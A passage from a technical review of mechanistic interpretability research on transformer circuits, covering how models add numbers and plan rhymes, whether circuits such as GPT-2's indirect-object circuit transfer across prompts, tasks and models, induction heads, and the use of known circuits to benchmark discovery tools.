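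The neuron account describes something close to a general rule, while the transcoder account describes a set of rough guesses and special cases. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompt. A graph for 1711 will naturally include features that specialise in numbers near 11, and Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. *The Circuits Research Landscape* also attributes the narrowness to transcoder training, which rewards activating few features at once. Goodfire measured each feature's direct effect on the scores in isolation and did not test the features by intervention. On this evidence, I trust the 2023 neuron account more as a description of GPT-2, and would treat the transcoder's list as hypotheses to test.

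### Addition, as a lookup table or a helix

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main streams. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

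Ameisen and colleagues call the middle step a *lookup-table feature* and explain why such a step is needed. A feature turns on when its total input passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers contributes its own amount. Suppose a single feature could detect a sum of 5 directly from the numbers, turning on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which together supply the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must too, so the feature would also turn on for a sum of 4 or 6.

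The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums written with a plus sign, including in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the publication year is the volume number, 36, plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They first studied how open models represent numbers and found a helix. Position along the helix represents a number's size, and angles around it represent the number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add by combining these angles, much as the small network trained on modular addition does. For last digits, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 (216 degrees) and 9 (324 degrees)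 add up to 540 degrees, which is the same angle as 180 degrees, the position of 5.

That rule covers all 100 pairs of final digits, while a lookup table needs separate entries for different pairs. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible and think their features show rougher and finer versions of the trigonometric method. They note that some important features in their graphs, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit the trigonometric description. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the researchers are more critical of their own tool. Transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because training rewards them for preserving information, not its shape. A smooth helix could therefore appear in a graph as many separate cases. Since the two teams studied different models, comparing their results can't show how much of the lookup table comes from the transcoder.

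### One run is not an algorithm

*The Circuits Research Landscape* compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", the record a programmer gets from running a program once. A graph can show how the model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The trigonometric account of addition came from looking at many sums together.

The features in an attribution graph can vary from one prompt to the next, even when the prompts are similar. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single "say during" feature was active on all of them. In the study of opposites, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism when their features are grouped into supernodes, yet share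 few of the individual features.

Researchers can move from traces to a general account by studying the transcoder's weights directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. The weights are usually hard to read because of interference, where two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided most of the interference by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense and formed a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph. But few other tasks have a complete list of inputs to check against. Even for addition, the researchers at first mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as "the sum ends in 5" because they had judged it from ordinary text.

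### Rhyme planning, from one graph to several studies

Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also influenced the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and injected "green", the last word was affected only if they did so at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, perhaps because the transcoder lacked features for the other words.

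The graph raised the question of rhyme planning, which researchers then studied with other methods and in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) developed measures of how early and how strongly a planned rhyme affects a line. Even the smallest models tested showed some planning, though it was weaker, and the positions that mattered varied between models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in the open Qwen3 models and argued that it develops as models grow. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's internal state. The classifiers did much better at the end of the first line and at the line break than at later positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage for the line break.

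The most direct challenge is *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), which repeated the Haiku experiments on open models with open cross-layer transcoders and could not reproduce the finding that planning happens at the line break. Intervening there had no effect on the rhyme in any condition, and features that anticipate a rhyme were no more common there than elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily contradict the classifiers, which can detect information at the line break that the model doesn't use from that position. The paper also notes that it searched for features that write a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in some other form.

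Together, these studies support the broad finding that some models prepare a rhyme before they reach it more strongly than they support the specific finding about the line break. Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning in code and cooking but found no distinct groups of features to search with. It attributes the clear rhyme features to the amount of poetry in the training data, and says that models may plan in other areas in ways this method can't detect.

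## Does a circuit found once hold for other prompts, tasks and models?

The indirect-object circuit was found in GPT-2 small on sentences built from 15 templates. Its use beyond that setting depends on *transfer*, meaning that a circuit found on one set of prompts, task or model also accounts for the behaviour on another. A circuit's algorithm can transfer without its parts, because a model can carry out the same algorithm with different heads. Here the parts include head 9.6, which copies a name to the last word, and the algorithm is to detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name.

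### Other prompts

The smallest change to test is the wording of the prompts, with the same model and task. Nainani and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object circuit in 2024. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), they found that the model reused the circuit but needed additional edges from the input.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a broader test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, each changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter (single letters instead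 of names).

For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG, the search that estimates each edge's importance from gradients, on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of the edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 new prompts from another variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit:

shortfall = f(circuit from j, prompts from j) − f(circuit from i, prompts from j)

Here f is faithfulness, and i and j are two variants of one task. Each pair of variants gives two tests, one in each direction. The researchers counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the noise in the scores, and they estimated that noise by resampling the test prompts.

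| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Those pairs include a series that differs only in which list item the prompt asks about. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits changed gradually with position. Edge overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between those for the first and eighth.

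When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, as a procedure for adding three numbers might include the steps for adding two, or two different mechanisms may share some parts. The seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction are the best evidence that one task can have separate mechanisms. Comparing lists of edges would not have revealed much of this, because the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

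A second experiment helps explain why researchers could miss such differences. Rai, Geva and Yao mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and ran the same search on Llama. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, matching the circuit found on addition alone. On entity binding it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on that task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as one algorithm: 15 per cent of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55 per cent only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent from both.

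The search produces such mixtures because it averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore propose first clustering the prompts by which edges matter on each one, then finding a circuit for every cluster. On a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts in GPT-2, their method made seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

The method is less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, it mostly separated the two variants, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. The resulting circuits showed a clear division for four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits.

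### Several circuits for the same prompts

A researcher can also find different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for them by running a search that learns which edges to keep, then running it again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. Their circuits also had to work with all other edges set to zero, which is a harsher test than replacing their values with those from another prompt.

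Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues call that close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent. Over 20 runs on the indirect-object task, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone got more than 90 per cent of the prompts right.

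The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This chain alone is right 86.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues describe head 10.7 as a negative head, which lowers the score of the right name. In the chain, nothing directs the head's attention, so it presumably attends to all the words about equally. It would then presumably lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. If so, the chain solves the task by a shortcut, not by the procedure that Wang and colleagues traced.

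Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads, which take over only after damage, because all the circuits are present and active in normal use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist. Testing a circuit with everything else set to zero shows what its parts can do alone, and the three-edge chain suggests that this may be quite different from what they do in the intact model. Removing any one of the chain's edges left the full model at 99.8 per cent or better, but removing two cut it to about 31 per cent. When the researchers removed either of the two large circuits, the rest of the model was right about 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though most of the other circuit remained. The few edges the two circuits share may explain this.

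The paper also offers a general explanation for why so many circuits exist. The edges' contributions roughly add up at the output, and there are so many possible subsets of edges that many will have nearly the same total. The total doesn't have to match exactly, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one.

On that reasoning, the number of circuits that pass depends partly on how lenient the test is, and one of the paper's experiments supports this. The researchers ran Edge Pruning from different starting points. The two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and 0.064 when they only had to choose the right name. A stricter objective allows fewer circuits, though the one it finds may still be wrong.

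### Other tasks

If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested for this by comparing the circuit for identifying indirect objects with the circuit for a task called Coloured Objects. A typical Coloured Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. It also includes one worked example to show that the answer should be a colour.

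They used path patching on GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and found this procedure for Coloured Objects:

1. Duplicate token and induction heads register that "pencil" in the question has appeared before.
2. Three *content gatherer heads* carry the identity of the object to the last position.
3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy one of them to the output.

The first and third steps also occur in the indirect-object circuit, largely with the same heads. The circuits differ mainly in the middle step, where the indirect-object circuit has three inhibition heads that mark what to ignore and a negative head that lowers the wrong name. Among the 2 per cent most important heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78 per cent) were in both circuits.

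GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours on the list but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the circuit from the other task was available, making these heads attend to the right targets should correct the answer. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

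Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers pointed the heads at the wrong colours and the negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent. This is better evidence that the circuit carries over, because the inhibition heads worked mainly through later heads, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

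The 78 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The researchers picked Coloured Objects because its solution looked similar, which makes it a favourable case. For comparison, only 3 of the 18 parts in the model's greater-than circuit were also in the indirect-object circuit, and 4 were in the Coloured Objects circuit. But 9 of those 18 parts are MLP layers, which the researchers left out of their search for the other two circuits. Counting only heads, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 9. In the circuit for naming capital cities, 4 of the 7 heads were shared with both the indirect-object and Coloured Objects circuits. Related tasks share more heads than unrelated ones, but the difference is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

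Li and Subramani tested whether the same circuit parts serve every task, rather than only two related ones. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, using 1,000 prompts per task. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard science questions from ARC.

The first is whether a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt. *Reuse* is the share of the parts important on one prompt that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If 20 parts matter on a prompt and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 90 per cent. The second is whether the circuit has *specificity*, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does:

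specificity gap = accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit − average accuracy it loses from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The results depended on the size of the parts:

| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, relevance patching | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
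| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

On average, therefore, ablating an EAP-IG circuit for one task, such as science questions, harmed another task, such as addition, about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit did. Ablating a neuron circuit did more harm to its own task than to others, but few of its neurons recurred across prompts. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to matter on 85 per cent of the prompts instead of half, reuse fell to almost zero. The exception to this specificity was indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This makes sense because GPT-2 solves that task mostly with attention heads.

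Most of the parts that tasks share are MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 parts in common, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text token, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Removing a whole MLP layer is likely to damage much of what a model does, so it is a poor test of how the model does any one thing. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced parts with averages instead of setting them to zero.

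In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits but recurred only slightly more often, so the features didn't combine the advantages of small and large parts.

Li and Subramani take this as a warning about studies like the one by Merullo and colleagues, because two tasks can share a part without sharing an algorithm. The warning applies fully to the 78 per cent figure, but less to the repair experiment, which used the indirect-object circuit to predict how particular heads would respond on a different task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes a related problem with its own two tasks. Both end in a yes or no, so the shared heads might handle only the answer, not the reasoning behind it.

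### Other models

GPT-2 small performed too poorly on the Coloured Objects task, so Merullo and colleagues repeated the indirect-object analysis in GPT-2 Medium before comparing the two tasks. They found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, and only the negative heads had a different role. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the score of the correct name, but the negative head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. That head was the most important one in the GPT-2 Medium circuit.

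They also briefly compared the ten heads with the most direct effect on the output in each task in two larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, the indirect-object and Coloured Objects tasks shared five of these heads. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, but five of the ten indirect-object heads still behaved the same way on Coloured Objects: four copied the token they attended to, and one made that token less likely. Larger models have more heads that can do a given job, which may be why the two tasks share fewer of them.

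In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the same distinction over the course of training. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text and saved at 154 points over 300 billion tokens. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for circuits for four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

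Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began moving names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the head that most strongly promoted the next item in a series lost that function, just as another head became better at it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To test whether the algorithm also remained stable, the researchers identified this model's indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measured each of its steps at earlier points. For the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' contribution and divided the effect by that of ablating every earlier head that could influence the name movers. The scores were generally above 50 per cent and didn't shift sharply when heads changed function. For the last step,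 in which heads copy the right name or suppress the wrong one, they stayed above 70 per cent. Larger Pythia models also had high scores.

The algorithm was similar but not identical across model sizes. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Unlike GPT-2 small's negative heads, the corresponding heads in Pythia and GPT-2 Medium help the model by suppressing the wrong name. Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

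This is good but limited evidence for transfer. The tests measure how much of the behaviour the known kinds of head explain, so an unfamiliar mechanism would appear only as a lower score. The Pythia models also share a design and training data, and the tasks are simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which could have a wider range of solutions, may behave differently. Li and Subramani found another kind of change over training in OLMo-2-1B, where the share of parts that recurred from prompt to prompt peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

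If a small model can't do a task, it may have no circuit for that task that could transfer to a larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied such a task in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The task was multiple-choice questions, where the model has to work out the answer and give the letter beside it. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68 per cent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version got 26 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give, though it did slightly better when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers.

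The study therefore tested whether the *methods* carry over to a large model, and to a considerable extent they did. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80 per cent of the direct push towards the right letter. Patching in these 45 parts recovered almost all of the model's performance. The most interesting were the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it, much as a name mover copies a name. These results cover only the end of the circuit. The researchers had preliminary evidence about earlier parts and didn't examine how the model knows the answer.

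Lieberum and colleagues' explanation of the correct letter heads transferred less well. On ordinary questions, they could reduce what each head uses to find the letter to a few directions without hurting performance. These directions seemed to encode a general property, such as "the third item in a list", which should not depend on the labels. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the explanation worked only partially. They call their results mixed. The second result matters more for transfer, because a small change to the prompt showed that they had located the heads but not fully explained them.

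### What would justify a generalisation?

None of these studies starts from a stated rule about which other models its findings should apply to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks such a rule. Psychologists study a sample of people to draw conclusions about a population, but interpretability researchers usually study whichever models are available and rarely say which population these represent. Trott defines a single model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, so a claim about other models should specify which of these can vary.

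It should also specify what stays the same. Heads within a layer have no meaningful order, so there is no reason to expect a given head number to do the same job in two models, even if both were trained on the same text. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence to look for instead:

| Kind | What two models would have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Heads that copy names, in GPT-2 and Pythia |
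| Developmental | The same job appears after a similar amount of training | Name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens across Pythia sizes |
| Positional | The parts are at similar depths | Heads in the middle layers of both models |
| Relational | The parts connect to the same kinds of parts | S-inhibition heads feed name movers in both GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Configurational | The parts occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights | A proposed comparison that the studies above didn't make |

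Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum, and says the other kinds give more reason to think that two circuits are really the same. He tested two of these, timing and location, on heads that attend to the previous token. In Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points, he measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in ten short stories. The heads emerged at about the same time in nearly every model, after roughly 2 billion training tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was less predictable. Even among copies of the smallest model, the strongest such head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

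A researcher could therefore predict when such a head will form in a new Pythia model more confidently than where it will form. Trott deliberately chose an easy case and measured only what the heads attend to, not their contribution to the predictions. He expects mechanisms to generalise best when their function concerns the tokens themselves and directly helps predict the next one. By contrast, "finding the indirect object" is a category that people imposed on the model, and Rai, Geva and Yao's results give a reason to doubt that such categories correspond to single mechanisms.

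Trott also considers the objection that automation makes a theory of generalisation unnecessary, because researchers could quickly find the circuits in each new model instead of guessing from older ones. He replies that such a theory would explain what makes two models alike, so having one is a measure of how much the field understands. He adds that automation would produce a huge number of findings about individual models, and researchers would still need a vocabulary to compare those findings.

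These replies will not persuade someone who only wants to check one particular model before it is released. Experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Li and Subramani suggest a more practical reply. The edges a search finds depend on the search method, the choice of prompts and the strictness of the objective. If a search of next year's model finds different edges, the mechanism may have changed, or the search may simply have found another set. To tell which, researchers need to test function, for example by redirecting the inhibition heads and checking whether the mover heads respond as the old circuit predicts.

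## What have finished case studies been used for since?

An exact list of heads or edges often fails to carry over to new prompts or another model, so most finished circuits describe one model doing one task. Researchers still use them because some of their parts turn up in many other models, and because a circuit that is already worked out is convenient for testing new tools.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

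The best-known recurring part is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in 2021 in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. If a text has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the current word is "Captain", an induction head attends to the earlier "Okafor" and raises its score as the next word. As in the indirect-object circuit, it usually relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which records at each word what the preceding word was.

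In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) built a much larger claim on the earlier work on induction heads. They proposed that these heads, including ones that match similar words as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

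Their evidence came from 34 models. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in loss rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 means that the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.) Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with one layer developed neither, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each head's key could mix in the key of the previous token:

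new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The case for large models was weaker. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models and rated the evidence from them as correlational. Some other ability that depends on combining layers could have emerged at the same time.

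Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran many of the missing ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased.

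Few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads of each kind tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters learned from examples about as well as they did after losing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads badly hurt performance. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference became less clear as models grew.

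Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design, and their results suggest a possible cause. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions beyond the first few, while removing induction heads raised it more later in the text. Olsson and colleagues' measure subtracts one position's loss from another's, so it largely misses an increase that is equal at both. In the conventionally trained model, function-vector heads mattered more even for late tokens. Induction heads contributed more in the other two models, one that gained depth during training by copying its layers and one that ran the same layers repeatedly.

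The original account has held up well for copying itself. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. But removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more.

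The evidence therefore suggests that induction heads are a common component with a known function, but that they are not the main explanation of how larger models learn a task from examples. They may still matter for how that ability develops. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and never saw the reverse. They speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Induction heads have also been studied theoretically. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's emergence, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the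 context length.

### One negative head on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name, but could only guess why. *Copy Suppression* studied the same head on ordinary web text, where its behaviour makes more sense. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, earlier layers predict the correct name by copying it, so the head lowers that name's score.

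Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96 per cent, when the model predicts the token, the head attends more strongly to an earlier copy of it than to any other token.

To measure how much of the head this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of that output that lowered the word's own score. The share explained is

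1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect averaged out)

where the change is the KL divergence from the intact model. The result was 76.9 per cent. If averaging out the head shifts the predictions by 1 unit, keeping copy suppression alone leaves a shift of 0.231.

This account is much broader than one covering 15 sentence templates, but it describes only one of 144 heads. The test also keeps the head's actual attention to the retained words, and the researchers say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but didn't work out the mechanism there. Even so, the study began with a puzzling detail of one circuit and produced a general description of what the head does.

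### Hand-found circuits as answer keys

Conmy and colleagues used published circuits to grade ACDC, counting an edge as correct if the published circuit included it. The indirect-object circuit has since been used to test sparse autoencoders too. Autoencoders are hard to judge because nobody knows which features a model really uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where earlier work had shown what information matters. In the Mary and John prompts, that is the receiver's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first.

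They used prompts labelled with these three facts to compute a *supervised* dictionary, one whose directions correspond to the facts by design. They then used it as a benchmark for ordinary autoencoders on three tests:

- **Reconstruction.** The model should still do the task when the dictionary's version replaces the activity in the circuit, and should fail when only the part the dictionary missed remains, along with an average.
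- **Control.** Swapping a few features should change a fact, such as the receiver's name, and the model's answer with it.
- **Interpretation.** A feature should be active when one of the facts, or a simple combination of them, holds, and inactive otherwise.

The autoencoders found interpretable features but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes to edit a fact than those trained on general web text. When two relevant facts were present, the autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the stronger signal, even if the difference was slight. They also split some two-valued facts, such as which name comes first, into many features with no clear meaning.

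This test depends on the explanation in the original case study. With only a list of important heads, Makelov and colleagues would have known where to look, but not which facts they should find there. Because people chose the facts, a dictionary organised around other concepts could be useful and still do badly on the interpretation test. The control test avoids this problem by ignoring what the features mean.

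A more basic objection is that the answer key may be wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit has no MLP layers and failed their hardest completeness test. An algorithm scores lower if it finds an edge that GPT-2 small uses but the researchers missed, and higher if it repeats one of their mistakes.

### Models built around a known circuit

One solution is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w" the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. The compiled model needs only an MLP layer that marks each "x" and an attention head that averages the marks.

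Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, so a tool could do well on them and fail on a real model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known circuits. Their procedure works roughly like this:

1. Run the known program and the transformer on the same input, such as "y x z x w".
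2. In both, overwrite one step with its value from another input, such as "x x x y y". With the marks overwritten, the program's output becomes 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.6.
3. Adjust the transformer's weights so that its output matches the program's.
4. Overwrite a part of the transformer that is outside the intended circuit, and adjust the weights so that the answer stays the same.

The fourth step was added to an existing method because parts outside the circuit could otherwise still affect the answer. The collection has 86 models, 85 that follow compiled programs and one that follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. Tests on 16 of the program models showed differences between discovery methods that were unclear in earlier comparisons.

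These models avoid the problem of incomplete answer keys, but they are easier to analyze than real language models. Each does a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The indirect-object model detects the repeated name, inhibits it and moves the other name in three steps, each assigned a whole layer. It has no backup heads or negative heads, so testing a tool on it doesn't show whether the tool works on the parts of GPT-2 small that caused the most trouble.

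### Published circuits, measured again

Even when a circuit is known by construction, test results depend on the method used. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with the compiled model that counts "x". Its attention head needs each letter's position, which it receives through an edge directly from the input. Because the positions are the same for every input, replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. If the value is replaced with zero instead, the head loses the positions and the edge looks essential.

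ACDC did poorly on compiled models when it replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, because the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three algorithms they tested to work on edges and made a key that matched the ablation. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

They also re-measured the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to keep 87 per cent of the model's performance. Each of these changes to the test moved the score:

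| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the receiver first |
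| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

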